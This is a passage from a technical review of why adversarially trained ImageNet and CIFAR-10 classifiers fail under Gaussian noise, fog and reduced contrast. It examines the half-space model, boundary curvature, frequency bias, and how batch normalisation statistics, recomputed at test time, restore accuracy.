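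However, the inequality bounds the distance to an error only from noisy images, not from the clean one. Suppose a network classified an ImageNet picture correctly after any change shorter than 90 and incorrectly after any longer one. No attack with a radius below 90 could succeed, but noise at σ = 0.25 almost always has a length close to 97, so the network would misclassify nearly every noisy copy. The inequality would still hold, because the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is zero when most copies are already errors.

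Kireev and colleagues take Ford and colleagues' argument to mean that better resistance to attack leads to better accuracy in Gaussian noise. The theorem supports this for attacks that start from noisy images. Adversarial training and the usual robustness tests start from clean images, where the conclusion also depends on an assumption like the half-space model.

Under the half-space relation, a network whose nearest errors are more than 5 away in ℓ2 distance must have an error rate below about 10⁻¹⁵ at σ = 0.6. Ford and colleagues therefore concluded that strong ℓ2 robustness on ImageNet would probably require either almost perfect accuracy in heavy noise or a network that deviates greatly from the half-space model. The ImageNet networks tested in 2021 deviated greatly from that model.

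### Testing the model on ImageNet

The Gaussian noise that Nandy and colleagues tested is much larger in ℓ2 norm than the perturbations they used to train their ℓ2 networks. Those perturbations had a norm of at most 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Noise length, ImageNet | Multiple of radius 3 | Noise length, CIFAR-10 | Multiple of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97 | 32 | 13.9 | 14 |
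| 0.5 | 194 | 65 | 27.7 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 291 | 97 | 41.6 | 42 |

In the half-space model, only movement towards the boundary matters, and the noise typically moves an image by σ in that direction. This is a twelfth of the ImageNet training radius of 3 at σ = 0.25, and a quarter at σ = 0.75. An image whose nearest error is more than 3 away should therefore be almost immune to all three noise levels, even though the total length of the noise would make failure unsurprising.

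Nandy and colleagues do not test this prediction, but their figures can be used to test it. Their ℓ2-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 35.4% of 2,000 sampled images under a 100-step PGD attack of radius 3. If PGD finds the nearest errors, those images all have d ≥ 3. The half-space model predicts an accuracy of at least Φ(3/σ) on noisy copies of them, which is 99.997% at σ = 0.75 and even closer to 100% at the lower noise levels. The network should therefore score about 35% overall even if it misclassifies every other image. The next table compares this minimum with the measured accuracy, in per cent.

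| σ | Predicted minimum, attack radius 3 | Predicted minimum, attack radius 1 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 0.3 |

The column for radius 1 is included because the workshop paper gives the test radius inconsistently. Its main table of attack results and its description of the attack both give 3, but another table with the same 35.4% gives 1. That table also lists the ℓ∞ radius as 8/255 instead of 4/255. Both values were probably copied by mistake from the group's CIFAR-10 models, which use radii of 8/255 and 1. The measured accuracy is far below the prediction with either test radius.

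Allowing for ImageNet's 1,000 classes doesn't fix the half-space model either. Each of the 999 wrong classes could have its own flat boundary, which gives noise more chances to cross one. But if every boundary is at least 3 away, the chance of crossing any of them at σ = 0.75 is at most 999 × 0.003%, or about 3%, so the predicted minimum accuracy falls only to 34%. With an attack radius of 1, this stricter calculation still gives 34% at σ = 0.25, but no useful minimum at the two higher noise levels.

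A stronger attack than PGD might find nearer errors and reduce the 35.4%. But for flat boundaries to explain the measurements, it would have to find much nearer errors around most of these images. Even halving all the distances to 1.5 would leave the prediction at σ = 0.25 almost unchanged. Sampling error is also too small to matter, at about two percentage points either way with 2,000 images.

This test is less clear for the ℓ∞-trained network. Resistance to changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value guarantees resistance only to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.016, because an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put the whole change into one value. The network probably resists much larger ℓ2 changes, but its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack does not show how large.

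### How a nearly flat boundary can fail

In a space with 150,528 dimensions, very little curvature is enough to make the half-space prediction wrong. Suppose a network is correct everywhere inside a ball of radius 1,570 and wrong everywhere outside it, and a picture lies 3 from the surface. This radius is about four times the greatest possible distance between two images of this size. Over a sideways distance of 3, comparable to the attack radius, the surface bends towards the picture by only 0.003, so a search close to the picture would not detect the curvature.

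Gaussian noise moves the picture almost entirely sideways. At σ = 0.25 it moves the picture by about 97, and over that distance the surface bends inwards by 3, which is the whole margin, so the network would misclassify about half of the noisy copies. It would be right on nearly all of them at σ = 0.2 and wrong on nearly all at σ = 0.3, although no attack with a radius below 3 could succeed. Real error regions are not balls, but the example shows that a network can strongly resist attacks and still fail suddenly as noise increases.

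Fawzi and colleagues' theorem makes the same dependence on curvature explicit. For purely random noise, their guarantee requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5n times the distance to the nearest error, multiplied by a further constant greater than 1. With n = 150,528 and a distance of 3, the radius must be more than two million. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a network that violates it may still do well. But it becomes stricter as the distance to the nearest error grows, and adversarial training increases that distance. Results for standard networks are therefore weak evidence about adversarially trained ones.

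Curvature is one cause of failure, but the errors in heavy noise may also lie in regions unconnected to the boundary nearest the clean image. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raises the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy to 47.3% at σ = 0.5 and 39.8% at σ = 0.75, above the predicted minimum, so a shift in the network's internal signals is probably the main missing cause.

The training objectives also do little to constrain the network's behaviour at other distances. Kireev and colleagues note that training on noise of a single σ averages the loss over a thin shell at distance σ√n from each image. This objective does not require a low loss inside the shell or beyond it. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with noise at σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest just below that level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise to only half of the training images largely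 fixed this. With the best noise level for each scheme, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 85.0% when half the training images were noisy and 80.5% when all were.

Even training on Gaussian noise does not guarantee resistance to somewhat stronger Gaussian noise. In Nandy and colleagues' comparison, the ImageNet network trained on noise at σ = 0.5 scored 60.9% at that level but only 0.9% at σ = 0.75. It also did worse with less noise, scoring 32.8% at σ = 0.25 and 22.0% on clean images.

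Adversarial training covers the whole ball around each image, including the short distances that training on noise can miss. It requires nothing of the classifier outside the ball, but some benefit often extends there anyway. Kireev and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 corruptions whose ℓ2 norms are about ten or more times larger. They suggest that a mechanism like the one in Ford and colleagues' argument may be responsible, but do not prove it for these corruptions.

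### Random changes inside the attack radius

Recent work on random perturbations mostly concerns changes no larger than the attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. It measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network stays correct when an image is changed at random within a small limit. In most cases, adversarial training improved this more than methods designed to improve it, but lowered accuracy on clean images somewhat.

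That result is useful for small disturbances, though it follows partly from the definitions, since the attacker could choose any random change within the ball. It does not extend to noise 14 or 32 times as long as the training radius.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer that can, in principle, apply to noise of any size. They write it in terms of the overlap between two distributions, one describing the random changes and the other concentrated where the network's loss is high. Substituting their definitions into the bound reduces it to a simpler form:

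$$P(\text{correct}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\text{average loss over the random changes}}{\text{smallest loss on any misclassified image}}$$

This is an application of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the loss on a misclassified image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.07 would therefore guarantee an accuracy of at least about 90%. Once the average loss reaches ln 2, the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy.

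Zhang and colleagues show that maximising their bound leads to a modified form of adversarial training that gives less weight to the most extreme attacked images. In their experiments, this training consistently improved probabilistic robustness. But the bound averages the loss over the same distribution of changes that the classifier is meant to resist. A low loss on attacks of radius 3 does not imply a low average loss on noise of length 97, so the theorem does not establish that resistance to small attacks extends to large noise.

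### The frequency account

Another explanation concerns which frequencies in an image a network relies on. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low-frequency waves making up the broad areas of light and colour and high-frequency waves making up the fine detail. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is white, meaning it is equally strong at all frequencies on average, so it mainly disturbs the fine detail, where natural images are weaker.

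*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial training and training on noise both make a network rely more on low frequencies. If so, both should improve accuracy on corruptions that affect fine detail, such as white noise, and lower it on fog and reduced contrast, which mostly alter the low frequencies.

To test this on CIFAR-10, they added one wave at a time to 1,000 test images, at a fixed strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks were far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, with an L2 norm of 8 in each colour channel, the same as white noise at σ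 = 0.25. The standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others on noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, but the others were much more accurate on high-frequency noise.

Yin and colleagues also trained an ordinary network behind a filter that removes high frequencies from every image, which helps to separate the effect of frequency from the other effects of adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

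| Corruption | Standard | Standard with filter | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 77.0 |

The filter alone produced about 40% to 45% of the gain from adversarial training on the three types of noise, and also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. This supports the account, but more than half of the gain comes from other causes, or from a subtler change in frequency use than a simple filter can imitate. The gain also depends on the standard network's starting score. Yin and colleagues' standard network started from a higher score on shot noise, so adversarial training added 15 points, compared with 23.5 in Ford and colleagues' results.

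Frequency content does not fully determine which corruptions a network can handle. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images carry much of their information in low frequencies.

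On ImageNet, they tested standard and noise-trained networks but no adversarially trained ones. Filtering out high frequencies raised a standard network's accuracy in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 49.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. Relying more on low frequencies can therefore help in white noise on ImageNet too. Yet Nandy and colleagues' adversarially trained networks scored 7 to 8 points below a standard one in the benchmark's Gaussian noise.

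Adversarial training may not create the same low-frequency bias on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the network design.

Nandy and colleagues' scores on other ImageNet-C corruptions suggest that much of the low-frequency bias is still present. Their ℓ∞-trained network scored 6.9% on fog, against 44.1% for the standard network, and 9.1% on reduced contrast, against 38.8%. It did better than the standard network on pixelation (56.4% against 43.8%) and JPEG compression (59.4% against 53.4%), which mainly damage fine detail. Defocus blur also removes fine detail but does not fit the pattern, because the ℓ∞-trained network did worse on it (23.9% against 39.1%). White noise does not fit the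 pattern either, so on ImageNet some other effect of adversarial training must outweigh any benefit from relying on low frequencies.

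## What noise does to batch normalisation inside the network

Noise makes a network's activations spread more widely than its stored statistics allow for, and each layer passes the distortion on to the next. Recomputing the statistics on noisy images corrects the scale of the activations but leaves the noise in them. This explanation fits the results on noise, fog and reduced contrast, but the studies behind it, from 2019 to 2025, do not directly measure how Gaussian noise shifts the activations of an adversarially trained network. They also do not explain why adversarially trained ImageNet networks are harmed more than standard ones.

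### One layer, step by step

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a small patch of the image, and repeats this at every position. If the weights are w and the patch is p, the output is w·p. Gaussian noise η changes this to w·p + w·η. The extra term has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Because the noise does not depend on the image, the variances add:

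$$\text{variance with noise} = s^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

Here s² is the variance on clean images, which the batch normalisation layer stored during training. On noisy images, the layer still subtracts the right mean but divides by too small a standard deviation, so its output has a variance of 1 + σ²‖w‖²/s² instead of 1.

The size of this error depends on the filter. Pixel values in ImageNet photographs have a variance of about 0.05. A filter that averages a 3 × 3 patch of one colour has ‖w‖² = 1/9, so noise at σ = 0.5 adds about 0.028, a little over half the clean variance. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has ‖w‖² = 2, and the same noise adds 0.5. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so this filter's clean output varies little. If the two pixels have a correlation of 0.95, the clean variance is 0.005, and the noise adds a hundred times as much.

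Most convolutional networks follow batch normalisation with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the activations are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, their mean after the ReLU is τ/√(2π), or about 0.40τ, so a larger spread raises the mean. The next table shows this for a channel with a clean variance of 1, to which noise adds 3. For simplicity, the learned scale is 1 and the learned shift is 0.

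| | Clean image, stored statistics | Noisy image, stored statistics | Noisy image, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before normalisation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation after normalisation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean after ReLU | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Clean signal's share of the variance before ReLU | 100% | 25% | 25% |

With stored statistics, the mean after the ReLU doubles. The increase is proportionally larger in channels that respond only to rare patterns. If the learned shift is −1, most clean activations are negative and the mean after the ReLU is only 0.08, but noise raises it to 0.40. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, but independent noise with mean zero still cannot lower the mean after the ReLU, because ReLU is a convex function.

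### How the error grows in the next layer

The next filter adds up many of these outputs, so their shifts can accumulate. Suppose it takes nine inputs like the one in the table, each with a weight of 1/3. Noise raises each input by 0.40 on average, so the weighted sum rises by 1.2. If the inputs vary independently, this sum has a standard deviation of 0.58 on clean images. With stored statistics, noise therefore shifts the normalised output by about two standard deviations and also doubles its spread.

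About 85% of this channel's activations are now positive, compared with half on clean images, and the mean after the ReLU is 2.2 instead of 0.40. For a filter with nine weights of −1/3, only about 15% of activations are positive, and the mean falls to 0.16. Some channels are therefore active almost everywhere and others almost nowhere, regardless of the image's content. A filter whose positive and negative weights balance avoids the shift in the mean, but it still has the extra spread.

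Recomputing the statistics removes both errors at each layer, but it cannot separate the image from the noise. In the example, the noisy activations have a correlation of only 0.5 with the clean ones, and dividing them all by 2 does not change that. Later layers can reduce the noise by combining positions. If nine positions carry the same signal and independent noise, averaging them raises the signal's share of the variance from 25% to 75%. The new statistics can therefore help most in a network whose later filters respond to patterns spread over many pixels. Adversarial training may produce more such filters, though this example cannot establish that. If it does, that would explain why recomputing the statistics helps adversarially trained networks so much more than standard ones.

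### Measurements of the shift

The clearest measurements come from a standard network. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, compared the activation statistics of a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet pictures with those on each ImageNet-C corruption. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another, and treated the activations as Gaussian. For one channel, the squared distance is then

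$$W^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$$

where μ₁ and s₁ are the clean mean and standard deviation, and μ₂ and s₂ are those on corrupted images. In the worked example, the distance before normalisation is 1.

A larger distance, averaged over all layers, went with a higher error rate, and the relationship was especially close within one family of corruptions. A straight line fitted to speckle noise predicted the error rates for the other types of noise to within about six percentage points on average. The shift was largest in the early and late layers that reduce image resolution. After Schneider and colleagues recomputed the statistics, the distance still predicted the remaining errors. This fits the worked example, where more noise both increases the shift and weakens the signal. The correlation alone therefore cannot show how much of the damage comes from the shift.

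For adversarially trained networks, the available measurements compare clean images with attacked ones. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that clean and attacked images produce significantly different normalisation statistics. They argue that mixing the two in one mini-batch makes the network less robust, because a single mean and variance must serve both. To address this, they tried separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and also normalisation layers that do not depend on the batch. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate layers in AdvProp to improve accuracy on clean images. They present the mismatch as a hypothesis, and the small gain that Kireev and colleagues obtained from AdvProp on CIFAR-10-C is only weak evidence that it holds for corruptions.

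A change of only 4/255 per pixel value can alter a layer's statistics because an attacker can match the change to a filter's weights. Each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 has 147 weights. If they are all the same size, this attack can shift the filter's output by as much as one standard deviation of the variation that Gaussian noise at σ = 0.19 causes in that output. An attacker cannot do this for all filters and positions at once, because their patches overlap. Still, the stored statistics of an adversarially trained network may include more variation than the small attack radius suggests.

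*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) plots the stored means and variances in the fifteenth layer of two ResNet-26 networks, one trained on clean images and one on attacked images. These statistics differ clearly, but the images may not account for all of the difference, because the two networks also have different weights. Feeding both kinds of image through one network would separate the effect of the images from the effect of training.

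Small attacks do not seem to work mainly by shifting the batch normalisation statistics. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested a normally trained network that classified only 0.2% of attacked images correctly. Updating the network's statistics on attacked images barely changed its loss on them. Also training the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation on attacked images raised accuracy to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for a fully adversarially trained network.

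*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports a more favourable result. Stored statistics did not match those of attacked batches, and using the batch's own statistics raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean images. The attack may account for some of the difference between the papers, since perturbations computed for a network with stored statistics become less effective once the statistics change. Gaussian noise is not computed for a particular network, so this effect does not explain improvements under noise.

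In the most recent theoretical work, *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025) address the error in estimating a layer's means and variances from a limited batch. Their method pulls the estimated means towards zero and adjusts the variances using information from all channels. They prove that this lowers the total squared error even when small random perturbations with mean zero affect the estimates. That could make statistics from a small batch more reliable. But stored statistics fail under heavy noise because the true means and variances have changed, and after a ReLU the noise no longer has mean zero.

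### Fog and reduced contrast

Fog and reduced contrast are a useful test because they change the activations without adding random noise to individual pixels. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the picture's average. If it reduces contrast to a tenth, a filter that responds only to differences between pixels gives outputs a tenth as large. With stored statistics, the mean after the ReLU in the worked example falls from 0.40 to 0.04. Fog adds a bright, uneven haze that raises average brightness and weakens contrast.

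Nandy and colleagues measured accuracy on both corruptions before and after recomputing the statistics. The table gives percentages averaged over the five ImageNet-C severities, with clean accuracy for comparison.

| Training | Clean, stored | Clean, new | Fog, stored | Fog, new | Contrast, stored | Contrast, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 74.4 | 44.1 | 58.3 | 38.8 | 50.9 |
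| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 9.1 | 43.0 |
| ℓ2, ε = 3 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 6.1 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 44.0 |

With stored statistics, the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks collapses on fog and contrast. New statistics raise it by 34 to 38 points, compared with 12 to 14 for the standard network. All three networks then keep 68% to 78% of their corrected clean accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained network still trails the standard one by 13 points on fog and about 14 on clean pictures, so fog no longer harms it much more than it harms the standard network.

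These results make the frequency explanation less convincing on ImageNet. Recomputing the statistics does not change any filter, so if the filters' reliance on low frequencies were the main cause, most of the accuracy loss should have remained. The mismatch in the statistics explains the recovery better.

Recovery is incomplete even for contrast, where the scale of the activations is the most obvious problem. This is probably because one mean and one variance per channel cannot correct two kinds of variation separately. Suppose a channel has a clean variance of 1, half from detail within pictures and half from differences in brightness between them. Reducing contrast to a tenth cuts the variance from detail from 0.5 to 0.005 and leaves the variance from brightness unchanged. Normalising with new statistics restores the total to 1, but detail now makes up only about 1% of it. Severe contrast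 reduction also loses detail permanently when the picture is saved with a limited number of brightness levels.

Ford and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast. Most of the loss came at high severities. At the mildest contrast setting, the adversarially trained network scored 86.7%, close to its clean accuracy. At the strongest, it scored 55.3%, while the standard network scored 85.7%. On the strongest fog, the adversarially trained network scored 44.2% and the standard network 76.6%. Kireev and colleagues also saw accuracy on fog and contrast fall with every training method they compared.

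Training on noise did even more harm. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise of up to σ = 0.1 scored 90.5% at the mildest contrast reduction and 19.4% at the strongest. Stored statistics could explain the drop, because noisy training images inflate the stored variances while low-contrast images produce unusually small activations. But Ford and colleagues did not recompute the statistics, so their results do not show whether the drop comes from the stored statistics or from a change in which features the network uses.

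### Overfitting to one noise level

Networks trained on a single noise level often fail at other levels, including on clean images. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. The ImageNet network that Nandy and colleagues tested after training at σ = 0.5 is an extreme case, and new statistics remove most of the problem:

| Statistics | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
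| Stored | 22.0 | 32.8 | 60.9 | 0.9 |
| New | 62.7 | 62.3 | 59.5 | 51.4 |

The result on clean images is the best evidence that mismatched statistics can themselves cause large losses in accuracy. Recomputing the statistics raises accuracy from 22.0% to 62.7%, with no added noise in the images and no change to the weights. The learned features evidently work on clean images once the activations have the right scale. At σ = 0.5, where the stored statistics already fit, recomputing them lowers accuracy slightly.

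In the worked example, training noise contributes three times the clean variance, so the layer stores a standard deviation of 2. Clean images then produce activations with half the expected spread, and the mean after the ReLU is 0.20 instead of 0.40. At σ = 0.75, the noise contributes 6.75 times the clean variance, so the spread is 39% too large and the mean after the ReLU is 0.56.

The example does not explain the relative size of the losses, though. Its activations are further from the expected scale on clean images than at σ = 0.75, yet the real network scores 22.0% on clean images and 0.9% at σ = 0.75. Activations that are too large may do more damage because the errors grow from layer to layer, or the extra noise may make the wrong scale more harmful. Nandy and colleagues did not test either possibility.

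Varying the noise during training largely prevents the failure on clean images. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for every image, between zero and a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 0.8, their ImageNet network still scored 72.4% on clean images, against 75.9% for one trained only on clean images. They used a different architecture, Inception v3, but that is unlikely to explain the contrast with 22.0%. When a mini-batch contains several noise levels, its mean and variance fit none of the images exactly, so the network has to learn to tolerate some mismatch. Training with a single noise level does not require this tolerance. Adversarial training may have the same weakness, because all its images are close to clean ones.

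Kireev and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does not leave a gap at smaller changes like the one left by all-noisy training because it uses much smaller perturbations. In their best all-noisy training on CIFAR-10, the noise had a length of about 2.8, while the best radius for ℓ2 adversarial training was 0.1.

Their ImageNet-100 results also show that stored statistics are only part of the cause. When half of the training images were noisy, the network's loss still had a local peak near σ = 0.2, between the clean images and the training noise, at about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45. The stored statistics average over clean and noisy training images, so they should fit images at σ = 0.2 better than clean ones. The weights must therefore have adapted to the two noise levels in training.

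Training only on noisy images gave 46.7% accuracy on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 47.5% for standard training and 55.2% when half the images were noisy. The best σ for all-noisy training was the smallest one tested, 0.001, and Kireev and colleagues attribute even this 0.8-point loss to σ-overfitting. That explanation is doubtful, because noise at σ = 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, far too little to change the statistics noticeably, and a difference this small could come from random variation between training runs.

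Nandy and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics strengthened the robustness guarantees they could derive from the noise-trained ImageNet network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, but weakened them for noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10. The large gains on ImageNet may therefore not hold for noise-trained networks in general.

### Networks without batch normalisation

If batch normalisation contributes to the failure, networks without it should lose less accuracy in noise. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained matching networks with and without batch normalisation, on clean images only. VGG8 and VGG13 are plain convolutional networks of 8 and 13 layers. For the Wide-ResNet, they replaced batch normalisation with Fixup, a way of choosing initial weights that keeps training stable. The table gives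 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, the latter averaged over its five severities.

| Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Noise, without | Noise, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| VGG13 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 64.5 | 43.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 63.3 | 51.2 |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by about one point but lowered accuracy under noise by 9 to 21 points. For all three designs, the version with batch normalisation made more errors on every type of noise at every severity. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, batch normalisation also raised the clean accuracy of a VGG8, from 92.6% to 94.5%, but lowered its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 83.6% to 78.1%.

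Galloway and colleagues tested four ready-made VGG networks on ImageNet, each with and without batch normalisation, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. In Gaussian noise, the 19-layer version scored 68.8% with batch normalisation and 64.9% without it, and the 16-layer version also did better with it. For the 11- and 13-layer versions, batch normalisation made a difference of less than a point. Its disadvantage on CIFAR-10 therefore does not hold in general.

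Even on CIFAR-10, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the stored statistics. Noise also shifts the activations in a network without batch normalisation, and removing the layer changes which weights the network learns. Galloway and colleagues suggest instead that batch normalisation discards information about the distances between inputs and may make a network rely more on texture, which noise damages. They did not test networks with recomputed statistics, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations, and none of their comparisons involved adversarial training.

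Schneider and colleagues made a more useful comparison by testing three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. They measured mean corruption error, which expresses a network's error rates as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so lower is better. The network with batch normalisation scored 76.7, the one with Fixup scored 72.0, and the one with group normalisation scored 72.4. Group normalisation calculates means and variances from groups of channels within each image. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics lowered the first network's score to 62.2.

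Group normalisation stores no statistics from training, so it adapts to each noisy image, yet it recovers much less than new batch statistics do. This may be because it gives all the channels in a group the same scale, while noise affects individual filters very differently. The networks also have different weights, and the scores average over all 15 corruptions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from noise.

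### Images of the loss gradient

Nandy and colleagues also displayed the loss gradient, which PGD uses to choose its steps, as an image. The bright areas show which pixels most affect the loss. For adversarially trained networks on clean pictures, these areas usually follow the object's outline. At σ = 0.5 and 0.75, the networks with stored statistics are also highly sensitive to background pixels. With new statistics, the bright areas are again mainly on the object.

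When the corruption mainly affects low frequencies, as blur and fog do, stored statistics instead make the gradient images blurry, and the ℓ∞-trained network is almost equally sensitive to all parts of the picture. New statistics restore a clearer outline here too. Nandy and colleagues conclude that the correction lets the networks extract relevant features again.

The pictures are consistent with that conclusion but add little evidence beyond the accuracy figures. They show only a few examples, the gradient values are rescaled and clipped for display, and there is no numerical score for how well the bright areas match the object. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to one image, so it does not show which information led to the prediction. The clearer outlines could accompany correct predictions regardless of what made the predictions correct.

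### Why the ImageNet networks are hit harder

Noise harms adversarially trained ImageNet networks more than standard ones. The mismatch between stored batch normalisation statistics and noisy images cannot explain this difference alone, because standard networks have a mismatch too. Adversarial training must either make noise shift the activations further or make the network more sensitive to a shift of the same size.

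The fog and contrast results favour the explanation that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to shifts in their activations. Noise makes activations spread too widely and reduced contrast makes them spread too little, yet the adversarially trained networks do worse than the standard one in both cases. Stronger responses to random noise could not explain the accuracy lost under reduced contrast. The possible causes of this sensitivity are conjectural. The networks might have smaller margins between the scores of competing classes, so that a moderate shift changes more predictions, and their features might depend more on an exact balance between channels.

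Adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to fog and contrast on CIFAR-10, as it does on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it improves accuracy in noise. The filters' weaker response to noise may outweigh their greater sensitivity to shifts on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Attack radius and image size also differ, and both could contribute to the difference between datasets.

A direct test would be to record the mean and variance of every channel in a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as σ increases, then replace the stored statistics one layer at a time to see where each network loses accuracy. Larger losses from similar shifts would mean that the adversarially trained network is more sensitive to them, while larger shifts in its activations would mean that the cause is how its filters respond to noise.

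## How test-time normalisation works and how much accuracy it restores

At σ = 0.5, test-time normalisation restores 70% to 79% of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose, but only 10% to 13% of what standard networks lose. It also removes most of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results on whether adversarial training helps under noise. The measurements date from 2020 to 2023.

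### The procedure

Test-time normalisation comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, trace it to adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2016. AdaBN computes new statistics over an entire new dataset. Three groups applied the idea to corrupted images at about the same time: Benz and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues, and Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

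The correction needs a batch of test images with the same kind of noise, but no labels. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. The batch passes through the network as far as the first batch normalisation layer.
2. That layer computes a new mean and standard deviation for each channel, pooling all the images and all positions in the channel.
3. The layer mixes these values with its stored statistics, normalises the activations with the result, and applies its learned scale and shift as usual.
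4. The activations move on to the next batch normalisation layer, which repeats steps 2 and 3, and so on until the network gives its predictions.

The order matters because each layer's correction changes the activations that the next layer measures. Nandy and colleagues control the mixture in step 3 with a weight ρ between 0 and 1:

$$\mu=\rho\,\mu_{\text{test}}+(1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{stored}},\qquad s=\rho\,s_{\text{test}}+(1-\rho)\,s_{\text{stored}}$$

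At ρ = 0 the network uses its stored statistics as usual, and at ρ = 1 it uses only those of the test batch. Values in between are useful when the batch is too small to give reliable estimates. Schneider and colleagues treat the stored statistics as if they came from N additional images. With n test images, the batch statistics get a weight of ρ = n/(N + n), which approaches 1 as the batch grows.

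Schneider and colleagues mix variances, while the formula above mixes standard deviations. The two versions agree at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 but can differ in between. For example, if noise makes a channel's standard deviation ten times too large, mixing standard deviations with ρ = 0.1 leaves it 5.3 times too large, while mixing variances with the same ρ leaves it 3.0 times too large.

The statistics can come from different images than the ones being classified. Nado and colleagues computed statistics on the first batch of 500 images with a given corruption, then reused them for all later batches with that corruption. This worked almost as well as recomputing them for each batch. Benz and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that the statistics depend mostly on the corruption and very little on the particular pictures. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the statistics differed clearly between clean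 and noisy batches but barely between batches of different pictures.

### The assumption behind the correction

The correction would work perfectly if a corruption did nothing to a channel except stretch and shift its activations. Suppose an activation has the value z on a clean image and az + b on the corrupted version, with the same positive a and the same b for every image and position. The channel's mean then changes from μ to aμ + b and its standard deviation from s to as. Normalising with the new values gives

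$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu+b)}{as}=\frac{z-\mu}{s}$$

The next layer then receives the same input as it would from the clean image. Schneider and colleagues assume that the corruption changes only the means and variances of the activations, and that the correct labels stay the same.

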